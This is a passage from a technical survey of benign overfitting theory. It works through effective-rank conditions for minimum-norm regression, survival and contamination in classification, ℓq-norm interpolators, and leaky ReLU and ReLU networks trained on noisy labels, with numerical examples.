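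Bartlett and colleagues' bound for the signal goes to zero when r₀/n does, provided that λ₁ and the length of θ stay bounded. Here r₀ is the total variance of the inputs divided by λ₁. Overfitting is benign if the two noise conditions, j/n → 0 and n/R_j → 0, also hold. Both noise conditions are necessary as well. The condition r₀/n → 0 is necessary only up to a logarithmic factor, and only for the least favourable θ.

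### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1, and weak directions that all have the same variance. A standard approximation to the risk gives more precise numbers than the theorem's constants allow. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) starts from this approximation. It uses the number h at which the shares λᵢ/(λᵢ+h) add up to n, where each share is the fraction of the true weight in direction i that the fit retains. If D is the sum of the squared shares, noise adds about σ²D/(n−D) to the risk. The squared length of z is about σ²/h.

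| Weak directions | Their total variance | Length of z | Noise cost | Share of a strong weight that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10σ | 0.02σ² | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 14σ | 1.0σ² | 0.995 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 100σ | 0.02σ² | 0.9999 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1σ | 0.013σ² | 0.50 |

In the first row, j/n and n/R_j are both 0.01, and their sum equals the exact increase in test error. With 2,000 weak directions, the sum is 0.51 and the exact increase is 1.0. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds only up to a constant factor.

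The noise component in the third row is seven times as long as the one in the second, but it adds only a fiftieth as much to the test error because it points in directions along which fresh inputs hardly vary. The noise component in the fourth row is the shortest and adds the least error, but that model would still predict badly. Its weak directions have so much total variance that they absorb half of the signal, and r₀ is about as large as n.

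So the variance in the weak directions must be small in total but spread over many of them. Bartlett and colleagues show that this is hard to achieve with a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions. If λᵢ is 1/(i^α·ln^β(i+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1, so that the variances decrease just fast enough to have a finite sum.

Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite and grows with n. Suppose the variances fall exponentially, and a small equal variance is added in each of d directions. Overfitting is then benign if d grows faster than n and the added variance totals much less than n but is not exponentially small. If the total were exponentially small, the original variances would need a number of steps proportional to n to fall to that level, so j would also be proportional to n.

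### Survival and contamination

A regression has to predict the right number, whereas a classifier needs only the right sign. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, measured what this difference is worth. They studied Gaussian inputs for which the true output depends on a single coordinate and has variance 1. Two numbers then describe any learned weight vector:

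- survival (SU), the learned weight on the true coordinate divided by its correct value;
- contamination (CN), the standard deviation of what all the other coordinates add to the prediction on a fresh input.

The prediction for a fresh input is SU·U + CN·V, where U is the true output and V is an independent Gaussian variable, also with variance 1. The excess squared error is therefore

(1 − SU)² + CN²

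The classifier errs when the prediction and U have opposite signs, which for positive SU means that V/U is below −SU/CN. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables follows the Cauchy distribution, so

clean test error = 1/2 − (1/π)·arctan(SU/CN)

If SU is 0.1 and CN is 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The classification error is only 3.2 per cent. Shrinking every prediction to a tenth of its correct size makes the squared error large but doesn't change the predictions' signs.

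This error falls much more slowly than in the two-class data model of the previous section, and is still 6 per cent at a ratio of 5. The true output is often so close to zero that a little contamination changes its sign.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the gap between the two tasks can persist however large n becomes. In one case that they also simulated, there are d = n^1.5 features, √n of them strong, and the true output depends on one of the strong ones. Let the strong features together hold a share n^(−u) of the total variance. As n grows,

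- for u below 1/2, both regression and classification errors go to zero;
- for u between 1/2 and 3/4, classification error goes to zero but regression error goes to 1;
- for u above 3/4, regression error goes to 1 and classification error to one half.

Both thresholds follow from the ridge formula. Each strong feature has variance d·n^(−u)/√n, and the weak ones have a total variance of about d. When u is above 1/2, survival is therefore about n^(1/2−u), which goes to zero. Contamination is about √(n/d), or n^(−1/4). The ratio of survival to contamination is n^(3/4−u), which grows when u is below 3/4.

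When the regression fails in this model, it is because the weak features absorb most of the signal. Memorised noise is not the cause, since the weak features always far outnumber the examples. Flipping each training label with a probability p below 1/2 multiplies survival by 1 − 2p but does not change the thresholds.

Judging a classifier by the length of its weights can be misleading. For the max-margin classifier, the margin relative to that length is 1/‖w‖, and many generalisation bounds improve as this ratio grows. In simulations with equally strong features from the same work, Muthukumar and colleagues found that adding features increased the ratio but made the classification error worse.

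Classification may lose its advantage when the labels are noisy and the classes lie far apart. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, studied two such classes in which each label is flipped with constant probability. As in the strong-signal limit of the previous section, their guarantee depends only on the covariance and not on the distance between the classes. It requires the same conditions as benign regression. They believe the true error behaves the same way but have no matching bound to prove it.

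### Norms other than Euclidean length

The results so far concern the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that popular training methods such as Adam favour other norms. The ℓq norm of w is (|w₁|^q + |w₂|^q + …)^(1/q). It is the Euclidean length at q = 2 and the sum of the absolute weights at q = 1, and it approaches the largest absolute weight, the ℓ∞ norm, as q grows. In some settings Adam ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

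*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave conditions for benign overfitting that cover general norms but require Gaussian inputs. Several papers in 2026 removed the Gaussian requirement. Kur and Bizeul (2026) describe their result in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* as the first proof of benign overfitting for non-Gaussian inputs with a norm that does not come from an inner product.

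Barzilai and Shamir cover every q above 1, including ℓ∞, for independent input coordinates with thin tails. Suppose that a fixed number of strong coordinates carry the signal, and that m weak ones have variance λ each. Write q′ for q/(q−1). Leaving out logarithms, overfitting is benign if

λ·m^(2/q′) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1)

where ≪ means "much smaller than". At q = 2 this reduces to λm ≪ n ≪ m, in agreement with Bartlett and colleagues. For q below 2, the right-hand condition becomes harder to meet. At q = 1.5, m must be well above n^1.5, which is about 32,000 for 1,000 examples, and at q = 1.1 it must be well above n^5.5. For the ℓ∞ norm the left-hand condition is the demanding one, since it requires λm² to be much smaller than n. This norm depends only on the largest weight, so a fit spread thinly over many weak coordinates is cheap, and those coordinates can take over the signal unless their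 variance is tiny. The first row of the worked example fails this test by a factor of 1,000, although the conditions are sufficient and not necessary.

At q = 1, benign overfitting can fail completely. Barzilai and Shamir take inputs whose coordinates are random signs times a constant, in a dimension exponential in n. For a suitable distribution of the label noise, the excess risk is at least σ²·log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance would give benign overfitting. The random-sign inputs behave differently because, with so many coordinates, every possible pattern of n signs appears in some column of X. The ℓ1 norm needed to fit what the strong coordinate leaves over then depends only on the largest leftover error, so the solution keeps that error small rather than the average error. The result shows that ℓ1 guarantees for Gaussian inputs do not automatically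 extend to other input distributions, but it leaves open what happens in less extreme dimensions.

Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, allow weak coordinates of unequal variance and noise with only four finite moments. For q between 1 and 2, their conditions replace R_j by

(Σλᵢ^(q′/2))² / Σλᵢ^(q′)

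where the sums run over the weak coordinates. At q = 2 this is R_j again, and the full set of conditions matches the known optimal one.

Donhauser and colleagues showed why one might want a q close to 1. When only one true weight is nonzero, a small q helps to find that weight but also concentrates the noise in fewer coordinates. With n² Gaussian features, a q slightly above 1 brings the error close to σ²/n, while q = 1 gives the larger error σ²/log n.

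### Small changes to the spectrum

The conditions on effective rank apply to the exact list of variances (the spectrum), which in practice is only estimated. Imanov and colleagues asked how much the spectrum can change before overfitting stops being benign. In their main example, one direction has variance 1 and n² directions have variance 1/n², so the excess test error from label noise goes to zero as n grows. They then raise n of the weak variances to 1/n. No variance changes by more than 1/n, yet the excess error from noise now converges to 0.17σ², which makes the overfitting tempered. This happens because half of the weak variance now lies in only n directions, which reduces the effective rank R₁ from n² to about 4n.

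Even enormous changes to a few directions have little effect on the share of the test error on noisy labels that comes from memorised noise. This share is the error from memorised noise divided by the sum of σ² and that error. Imanov and colleagues prove that altering c directions, by any amount, changes this share by at most 3c/n. The effect depends on how many directions cross the level h from the worked example, since directions far above or far below h have almost no influence.

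They tested this on 3,000 random features computed from small images of handwritten digits, with 300 training examples. Multiplying the variance of the five strongest directions by 1,000 left the share at 0.56. Doing the same to 300 weak directions raised it to 0.73, although this changed the covariance matrix far less by the usual measure. In one test, amplifying the 20 strongest directions raised the share to 0.78, but the formula predicted no change. They attribute this discrepancy to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images, which a theory based on the spectrum alone cannot capture.

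### Joining two inputs

Spectra also change when a model receives a second set of measurements of the same object. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* compares training on either input alone with training on both together. It proves that, in regression, if each input alone satisfies r₀/n → 0, j/n → 0 and n/R_j → 0, the joined input does too, however the two inputs are correlated.

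Regression can be benign without meeting all three conditions, but then the protection disappears. In one construction, the label depends almost entirely on the difference between two nearly identical strong coordinates, one in each input. Neither input alone reveals this difference, so the best possible prediction from either is poor, and the minimum-norm solution nearly matches it. With both inputs the label is perfectly predictable in principle, but the difference has a variance of only 1/log n and the weak directions swamp it, so the excess risk stays above one half. Part of this failure comes from how excess risk is defined. It compares each model with the best prediction from its own inputs, and joining the inputs makes that best prediction much better.

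Classification has no comparable protection. Two benign inputs can become harmful together, two harmful ones can become benign, and every other combination also occurs. An example with n = 10,000 shows how two good classifiers can combine into a bad one. Up to constant factors, survival and contamination in the construction are:

| Input | Survival | Contamination | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
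| First alone | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.3% |
| Second alone | 1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.1 | almost 50% |

The first input has weak directions with a large total variance, which shrink the signal but spread the noise very thinly. The second has about 100 strong directions unrelated to the label, which pick up noise, but almost all of its signal survives. The joined input has both kinds of direction, so it has the first's shrunken signal and the second's contamination.

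## Leaky ReLU networks: a non-linear network that behaves like a linear classifier

The split into a signal and a noise component also works for a network of leaky ReLU neurons, even though its output is not a linear function of the input. Karhadkar and colleagues study a network of 2m neurons, in the data model they use for linear classifiers. Half of the neurons add to the output and half subtract from it:

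f(x) = Σ₊ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) − Σ₋ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

Here σ(s) = max(s, αs) is the leaky ReLU, Σ₊ runs over the m adding neurons, and Σ₋ runs over the m subtracting ones. The network predicts +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative. Training changes only the weight vectors wⱼ. The leak α is above 0 and at most 1. At α = 1 each neuron outputs its sum unchanged, so the network is a linear classifier. A smaller α makes the network less linear.

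### Signal and noise in each neuron

Each neuron's weight vector can be written as wⱼ = aⱼ·v + zⱼ, where zⱼ is perpendicular to the signal direction v. Karhadkar and colleagues measure the noise in the whole network by the Frobenius norm ‖Z‖_F of the matrix Z whose rows are the vectors zⱼ. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths ‖zⱼ‖².

The signal can differ between the two classes, because the network can respond more strongly to v than to −v. The two responses are A₁ = f(v) and A₋₁ = −f(−v), and for a linear classifier both equal a. If α = 0.1 and a single adding neuron has aⱼ = 1 while all the others have aⱼ = 0, then A₁ = 1 but A₋₁ = 0.1, so a little noise is enough to make the network misclassify inputs of class −1. The smaller response, A_min, therefore measures how much signal the network has for its weaker class.

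On a fresh input with true label y, neuron j computes the sum √γ·y·aⱼ + √(1−γ)·⟨zⱼ, **n**⟩. A change in this sum changes the neuron's output by at most the same amount. Removing the noise terms therefore changes f(x) by no more than their total absolute size, and

y·f(x) ≥ √γ·A_min − √(1−γ)·Σⱼ|⟨zⱼ, **n**⟩|

The last sum is typically no larger than about √(2m/d)·‖Z‖_F. From this Karhadkar and colleagues derive, for positive A_min,

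clean test error ≤ exp(−c · γd/((1−γ)m) · (A_min/‖Z‖_F)²)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent looks like t² for a linear classifier, except that a/‖z‖ has become A_min/‖Z‖_F and there is an extra division by m.

The division by m only corrects for spreading the same weights over more neurons. A linear classifier w can be copied into the network by putting w/((1+α)m) in every adding neuron and the negative of that in every subtracting one. Since σ(s) − σ(−s) = (1+α)s, the network's output is then ⟨w, x⟩. Its A_min is a, and its ‖Z‖_F is √(2/m)·‖z‖/(1+α), which shrinks as m grows even though the predictions stay the same. Multiplying ‖Z‖_F² by m removes this dependence on m.

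### Approximate margin maximisation

The linear proof limits the noise component by comparing the learned weights with the max-margin classifier. For a network trained on the hinge loss, nobody has an exact description of the solution that gradient descent reaches, so Karhadkar and colleagues use a weaker property. Let w* be the max-margin linear classifier of the training data. A training method is approximately margin maximising with factor M if, on every data set that some linear classifier can fit,

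- every training example ends with a margin of at least 1, and
- ‖W‖_F ≤ M‖w*‖, where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the neurons' weight vectors.

They prove that gradient descent on the hinge loss has this property with M = C/(α√m), where C is a constant. The proof adapts a classical argument about the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. It tracks ‖W‖_F² and the network's alignment F with w* during training. F is the sum of ⟨wⱼ, w*⟩ over the adding neurons minus the same sum over the subtracting ones. Let η be the step size, and call an example active at a given step if its margin is below 1. For weights that start at zero, the argument goes as follows.

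1. Each active example raises F by at least 2mαη per step. It moves all 2m neurons by η or αη times its input, always in the direction that favours its recorded label, and w* gives that example a margin of at least 1.
2. Each active example raises ‖W‖_F² by at most 4η per step. At most 2η comes from the example's current margin, which is below 1. The rest comes from the squared length of the step itself, which is at most 2η per active example if η ≤ 1/(mn·max‖xᵢ‖²).
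3. Let U be the number of active examples, added up over all steps so far. Then F ≥ 2mαηU and ‖W‖_F² ≤ 4ηU. But F can never exceed √(2m)·‖w*‖·‖W‖_F, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first bound grows like U and the second only like √U, so U cannot exceed 2‖w*‖²/(α²mη).
4. Training therefore runs out of active examples after finitely many steps. At that point every margin is at least 1, and ‖W‖_F is at most √8·‖w*‖/(α√m).

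Starting each neuron with small random weights, of length at most √α/(m·min‖xᵢ‖), changes only the constant. The copy of w* described above has a Frobenius norm of √2·‖w*‖/((1+α)√m), so the trained network's norm is at most 2(1+α)/α times that of the copy. This factor is 6 at α = 0.5 and 22 at α = 0.1.

This argument holds in any dimension and for any training set whose labels some linear classifier fits. In the data model used here, such a classifier almost surely exists when d ≥ n, even with flipped labels. Brutzkus and colleagues used a similar argument in 2018. However, Karhadkar and colleagues point out that the 2018 guarantee for new inputs assumes that a linear classifier fits the whole population, which is impossible with label noise.

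### The three theorems

Karhadkar and colleagues prove three results about the network that gradient descent reaches. In each, the network fits every training label, and the bound on clean test error holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. "At least of order n" means at least a large enough constant times n, and "at most of order n" means at most a small enough constant times n.

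- **Upper bound.** Suppose n is at least of order log(1/δ), d is at least of order n, k is at most of order α²n, and γ is at least of order 1/k. Then the error is at most exp(−Cα²d/k).
- **Lower bound.** Suppose n is at least of order k, d is at least of order n, and k is at least of order log(1/δ) + 1/α. Then the error is at least exp(−Cd/(αk)), whatever the signal strength.
- **Harmful overfitting.** Suppose n is at least some constant, d is at least of order n + log(1/δ), and γ is at most of order α³/d. Then the error is at least 1/8, whatever the number of flipped labels.

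For a fixed leak, the first two bounds have the same form as those for a linear classifier with a strong signal, and the error goes to zero as d/k grows without limit. The two bounds match less well when α is small. At α = 0.1, their exponents differ by a factor of 1,000, not counting the constants.

The proof of the upper bound follows the linear case, with A_min replacing a. If √γ·A_min were below 1/2, m‖Z‖_F² would have to be at least of order n. But approximate margin maximisation bounds m‖Z‖_F² above by a constant times (1/γ + k)/α², which is too small under the theorem's conditions. So √γ·A_min is at least 1/2, which means the network must have learned the signal in both classes.

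For the two lower bounds, Karhadkar and colleagues reduce the network to a linear classifier. Let w_lin be the sum of the adding neurons' weight vectors minus the sum of the subtracting ones. Then for every input

f(x) − f(−x) = (1+α)·⟨w_lin, x⟩

If w_lin misclassifies x, the network must misclassify x or −x, since classifying both correctly would give the left side the correct sign. An input x with label y is as likely as −x with label −y, so the network's error is at least half the error of w_lin. The linear formula then applies to w_lin, provided that its noise component is not much smaller than the noise in the individual neurons. This condition holds because each active example moves all the adding neurons one way and all the subtracting ones the other way, by amounts that differ by at most a factor of α, so the noise components reinforce one another in w_lin instead of cancelling.

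The halving also explains why the third theorem gives a bound of 1/8 instead of one close to 1/2. If w_lin is no worse than guessing, this argument cannot give a bound above 1/4. The argument shows that the overfitting is harmful, but not whether it is tempered or catastrophic. The theorem also holds for k = 0, so with such a weak signal the network predicts badly even when all its training labels are correct.

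### Signal strengths between 1/d and 1/k

The theorems do not cover values of γ between about α³/d and 1/k. For 100 examples with 10 flipped labels in 10,000 dimensions, this range is 0.0001 to 0.1, ignoring constants and the leak. The max-margin linear classifier has an error of 0.47 at the lower end and below 10⁻³³ at the upper end, so its entire transition from harmful to benign overfitting happens within this range.

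The condition that γ be at least of order 1/k is also odd, because it requires a stronger signal when fewer labels are wrong. Karhadkar and colleagues say they need it to guarantee that the network fits the data through the signal and not the noise, but a weaker condition is enough for their proof. The contradiction described above already arises when γ is at least of order 1/(α²n), which does not involve k. When γ is between that value and 1/k, the same steps bound the error by exp(−Cα²γd), a bound that weakens gradually as the signal does.

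With this extension, the gap runs from α³/d to 1/(α²n). If d is proportional to n and the leak is fixed, the two ends differ only by a constant factor. If d is much larger than n, the gap is still wide, but earlier work on high-dimensional data covers most of it.

### Earlier proofs for nearly orthogonal data

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had already proved benign overfitting for a network of this kind, with a leaky ReLU whose corner they rounded off and with the logistic loss. With one extra assumption about the noise, they take over Chatterji and Long's data model for linear classifiers (yμ plus noise, with a small share of labels corrupted by an adversary) and the requirement that d be at least of order n² log n and n‖μ‖². The squared length ‖μ‖² must also be at least of order log n. Gradient descent then fits every label, and the error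 on noisy test labels is at most

p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd))

Since ‖μ‖² is about γd, the exponent is of order nγ²d. This is the same as t² for the max-margin linear classifier with a weak signal, so overfitting is benign when γ is well above 1/√(nd).

As in Chatterji and Long's linear proof, the main step is to show that the flipped examples do not dominate training. With the logistic loss, an example with margin u enters each update with a weight of 1/(1+eᵘ). Flipped examples have smaller margins early in training, and so larger weights. If their weights stayed much larger than the others', they could turn the network away from the signal. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett prove that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays below a constant throughout training. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, an update on one example hardly changes the margins of the rest. An example with a large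 weight therefore gains margin faster than the others, and its weight falls back towards theirs.

Many earlier analyses assumed a very wide network whose weights barely move, because such a network is almost a linear function of its weights. In the setting of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, the network can have any width, and its weights move far from their starting values in the first step and keep growing as long as training continues. *Benign Overfitting of Non-Smooth Neural Networks Beyond Lazy Training* (Xu and Gu, 2023) extended the result to ordinary leaky ReLU and ReLU networks by removing the need to round off the activation function's corner.

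For Gaussian noise and weak signals, no learning method can guarantee a clean test error below c·exp(−c′nγ²d), even from correctly labelled data. This follows from a result of Giraud and Verzelen cited by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett. When γ is of order 1/√(nd) or less, this bound is at least a positive constant, so in dimensions above order n² log n, leaky ReLU networks have the same threshold as linear classifiers. The case of dimensions between n and n² log n, with signal strengths between 1/√(nd) and 1/n, remains uncertain.

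### Why the network becomes an average

Frei and colleagues' 2023 paper on linear classifiers and leaky ReLU networks studies the end point of training instead of its course. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic loss turns the weights towards a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the network with the smallest weight norm whose margins are all at least 1. That network always satisfies the conditions, but others can too because the problem is not convex. The paper's result covers every network that satisfies them.

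The KKT conditions make each neuron a weighted sum of the training inputs. Example i enters with a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, multiplied by 1 if the neuron's sum on that example is positive and by α if it is negative. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a neuron's sum on a training example depends mainly on that example's own term. So every adding neuron has a positive sum on all the examples labelled +1 and a negative sum on all those labelled −1, and for the subtracting neurons it is the other way round. Up to a common factor, all the adding neurons then have the same weight vector w₊, and all the subtracting ones have the same vector w₋:

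- w₊ = (sum of λᵢxᵢ over examples labelled +1) − α·(sum of λᵢxᵢ over examples labelled −1)
- w₋ = (sum of λᵢxᵢ over examples labelled −1) − α·(sum of λᵢxᵢ over examples labelled +1)

The network predicts +1 when σ(⟨w₊, x⟩) is larger than σ(⟨w₋, x⟩). Since σ is an increasing function, this happens exactly when ⟨w₊, x⟩ is larger than ⟨w₋, x⟩. The prediction is therefore the sign of ⟨w₊ − w₋, x⟩, and

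w₊ − w₋ = (1+α)·Σᵢ λᵢŷᵢxᵢ

So the trained network makes the same prediction as a linear classifier on every possible input, although its output is not linear.

The weights λᵢ are also similar in size. The quantity q measures how close the data are to orthogonal. If q is at least 3/α³ and all inputs have the same length, the largest λᵢ is at most (1/α²)(1 + 2/(αq−2)) times the smallest. For α = 0.5 and q = 24, the largest is at most 4.8 times the smallest.

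The larger this ratio is, the fewer wrong labels the proof works for. In the worst case, all the flipped examples have the largest weight and all the others have the smallest. If the ratio is τ and the flip probability is p, the signal in the weighted sum is proportional to (1 − p) − τp, which is positive only when p is below 1/(1+τ). Frei and colleagues prove benign overfitting for flip probabilities up to 0.49α². This limit is 12 per cent at α = 0.5 and half a per cent at α = 0.1, compared with 49 per cent for a linear classifier.

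This limit is probably too strict. For exactly orthogonal inputs of length 1, the margin of example i is proportional to (1+α²)λᵢ. All margins equal 1, so the weights λᵢ are all equal, whatever the leak α. Karhadkar and colleagues also allow only a share of flipped labels of order α², but their factor of 1/α comes from the worst case in the perceptron argument, in which every active example moves every neuron by the smaller amount.

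### How an average learns the signal and fits flipped examples

The simplest such classifier gives every example the same weight, so that w = Σᵢ ŷᵢxᵢ. In the data model used here, it splits into

w = √γ·(n−2k)·v + √(1−γ)·Σᵢ ŷᵢ**n**ᵢ

On a training example, the signal part contributes γ(n−2k) to the margin if the label is correct and −γ(n−2k) if it is flipped. The noise part contributes about 1 − γ in both cases, because the example's own noise vector is in the sum and has an inner product of about 1 with itself. The other n − 1 noise vectors add a random amount of size √(n/d). A new input gets the same signal contribution and a random amount of the same size, but its noise vector is not in the sum.

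The average therefore both fits the flipped examples and predicts well if γ(n−2k) is below 1 but well above √(n/d). The table gives typical margins for 100 examples, 10 of them flipped, in 10,000 dimensions, where √(n/d) is 0.1. For the fresh input, the margin is the score times the true label.

| Signal strength γ | Correctly labelled example | Flipped example | Fresh input | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
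| 0.001 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.005 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00003 |
| 0.02 | 2.58 | −0.62 | 1.60 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |

At γ = 0.005, the average fits the wrong labels with a margin of about 0.60 and still classifies almost every new input correctly. At γ = 0.02, the signal outweighs each flipped example's noise term, so the average no longer fits the wrong labels. A classifier can then fit them only by giving them more weight than the other examples, so it is no longer close to a uniform average.

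Frei and colleagues also apply the averaging argument to two other kinds of data. In the first, the inputs come from several nearly orthogonal clusters, each with its own label, and the number of clusters can grow slowly with the dimension. In the second, the label is the sign of a single Gaussian coordinate with variance d^ρ, and the other coordinates have variance 1. For ρ between 1/2 and 1, and d at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)) up to logarithmic factors, the error on noisy labels exceeds p by at most about d^(1/2−ρ). This excess falls much more slowly than exponentially because many inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes.

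### What a lower dimension gains

The requirement that d be of order n² log n comes from considering the noise vectors in pairs. Two of them typically have an inner product of size about 1/√d, and the largest among all pairs is about √(log n/d). Near-orthogonality requires n times this largest value to be small, which covers the worst case, where all the inner products shift an example's margin in the same direction. In practice their signs vary and they largely cancel. In the table's example, 100 inner products of typical size 0.01 could add up to 1, but their sum is usually about 0.1.

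Karhadkar and colleagues instead use the singular values of the whole noise matrix, as in their linear theorem. These values reflect this cancellation, so d need only be a large enough multiple of n. For 1,000 training examples, n² log n is about 7 million, while a multiple of n may be a few thousand. They also don't have to track which neurons are active on which examples, which becomes difficult when the noise vectors are correlated.

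The new approach also allows stronger signals. The signal parts of two inputs alone contribute about γ or −γ to their inner product, so near-orthogonality requires γ to be below about 1/(3n), however high the dimension. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett's condition that d be at least of order n‖μ‖² has the same effect. The upper bound of Karhadkar and colleagues applies from about that signal strength upwards, so the two approaches cover almost separate ranges and the later theorem does not replace the earlier ones.

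As with linear classifiers, a dimension d proportional to n is not enough to make the error go to zero. For a fixed leak and a fixed share of flipped labels, an error below ε requires d of order n·log(1/ε). The training data must also be linearly separable, and data with noisy labels usually isn't when n is much larger than d. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, so it fails even the weaker condition on d. The 2024 theorems do not settle whether a network with more weights than training examples can overfit benignly when the examples outnumber the input dimensions, a question Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett raised in 2022.

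## ReLU networks with hinge loss: three possible outcomes

An ordinary ReLU network can finish training without fitting its wrong labels, even when some setting of its weights would fit them all. When the weighted sum of an ordinary ReLU neuron's inputs is negative, a small change in its weights does not change its output, as it would in a leaky ReLU neuron. If this sum is negative for every neuron on the same training example, that example has no further influence on gradient descent.

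In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) proved that training a two-layer ReLU network can have three outcomes, depending mainly on the signal strength γ. With a very weak signal, the network fits every label and predicts badly. With a moderate signal, it fits every label and predicts well. With a stronger signal, it still predicts well but never fits the wrong labels.

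### The setting and the three theorems

The data model is nearly the same as before, but there are now 2n training examples, n from each true class, and k in each class have flipped labels. So n and k here are half of what they were in earlier sections. The input noise **n**ᵢ has length exactly 1, so every example contains the same amount of signal and the same amount of noise. George and colleagues chose this to simplify the proof, and they believe roughly equal amounts would also work.

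As in the previous section, the network has m neurons that add to the output and m that subtract from it, but the activation is now σ(s) = max(0, s). Gradient descent on the hinge loss uses all the examples at every step and changes only the weight vectors, which start in random directions with lengths below the step size η.

Let δ be the allowed probability of failure, and let c and C stand for small and large constants that can differ from one theorem to the next. If η is small enough, training stops after at most about n/η steps, with one of these results:

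- **Harmful overfitting.** If γ is at most c/√(nd), every example reaches a margin of 1, and the clean test error is at least 1/8.
- **Benign overfitting.** If γ is between C√(log(n/δ)/d) and c/n, every example reaches a margin of 1, and the clean test error is at most exp(−cdγ²).
- **No overfitting.** If γ is between c/n and c/k, every correctly labelled example reaches a margin of 1. The flipped examples activate no neurons, so the network's output on them is 0 and their hinge loss stays at 1. The clean test error is again at most exp(−cdγ²).

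All three theorems require nearly orthogonal noise vectors. For the two kinds of overfitting, this means d must be at least of order n² log(n/δ). The benign and no-overfitting theorems also require fewer than 1 per cent of the labels to be wrong, while the harmful theorem allows any number, including none. The width m only has to grow like the logarithm of n, and two neurons of each kind are enough for no overfitting.

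### Counting updates

Earlier proofs for the logistic loss showed that no example has much more influence on an update than any other. That approach fails for the hinge loss, because an example loses all its influence as soon as its margin reaches 1. Little was also known about which perfect fit training with the hinge loss reaches. George and colleagues point out that even for linear classifiers, losses of this kind can lead to a direction with a poor margin.

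They count updates instead. An example updates a neuron at a given step if its margin is below 1 and the neuron's sum on it is positive. The update adds η·ŷᵢxᵢ to the weights of an adding neuron and subtracts the same vector from those of a subtracting one. In this data model,

ŷᵢxᵢ = ±√γ·v + √(1−γ)·**n**ᵢ

with a plus sign for correctly labelled examples and a minus sign for flipped ones. (The noise is equally likely to point either way, so **n**ᵢ can absorb the sign of the label.) Suppose an adding neuron has received G updates from correctly labelled examples and B from flipped ones, with Tᵢ of them from example i. Apart from its tiny starting weights, its weight vector is then

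w = η√γ·(G − B)·v + η√(1−γ)·Σᵢ Tᵢ**n**ᵢ

The first term is the neuron's signal component, and the second is its noise component. The noise component therefore records how often each example has updated the neuron.

The effect on margins is just as simple. If a neuron is active on an example, meaning that its sum there is positive, then one update to that neuron changes the example's margin by about

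- +η if the example itself made the update;
- +ηγ if another example of the same kind made it (both correctly labelled or both flipped);
- −ηγ if an example of the opposite kind made it.

The small overlaps between noise vectors add an error to the last two values.

These rules explain why training stops. An example starts with a margin of about 0, so it needs about 1/η of its own updates to reach 1, plus enough to make up for what the opposite kind takes away. Now let G and B be totals for the whole network. Up to small corrections,

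G ≤ 2(n−k)·(1/η + γB) and B ≤ 2k·(1/η + γG)

Substituting one inequality into the other bounds both totals if 4k(n−k)γ² is below 1. For n = 1,000, k = 5 and γ = 0.0005, this product is about 0.005, so the two kinds of example hardly affect each other. After finitely many updates, every example must either have a margin of at least 1 or activate no neuron. The rest of the proof determines which outcome applies to the flipped examples.

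### Two phases of training

In the first phase, no example has reached a margin of 1. Each neuron starts out active on about half of the examples, most of them correctly labelled, so the first step gives most adding neurons a signal component along v and most subtracting neurons one along −v. From then on, a typical adding neuron is active on all n − k correctly labelled examples of class +1 and on none of class −1.

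Consider a flipped example with the recorded label +1. To fit it, the network needs adding neurons that are active on it. At each step, its own update raises such a neuron's sum on it by η, while the correctly labelled examples lower the sum by about ηγ(n−k). The net change is

η·(1 − γ(n−k))

This is positive when γ < 1/(n−k) and negative when γ > 1/(n−k), so the outcome changes near γ = 1/n.

In the second phase, the correctly labelled examples have margins close to 1. Each stops updating the network when its margin reaches 1, and starts again if updates from flipped examples push it back below 1. The flipped examples keep updating the network until they either reach a margin of 1 or no longer activate any neuron.

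The table shows approximate margins during this process for n = 1,000 and k = 5, assuming exactly orthogonal noise vectors and a very small step size.

| Example and time | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled, end of first phase | 1 | 1 |
| Flipped, end of first phase | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| Flipped, end of training | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh input, end of first phase | 0.33 | 0.83 |

### Carrier neurons

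At γ = 0.0005, a flipped example gains about 0.5η per step at each suitable neuron, compared with 1.5η for a correctly labelled example, so its margin is still well below 1 when the second phase begins. The network can finish fitting the example only if at least one neuron with the right sign remains active on it. George and colleagues call a neuron a carrier of an example if it stays active on that example throughout a stretch of training.

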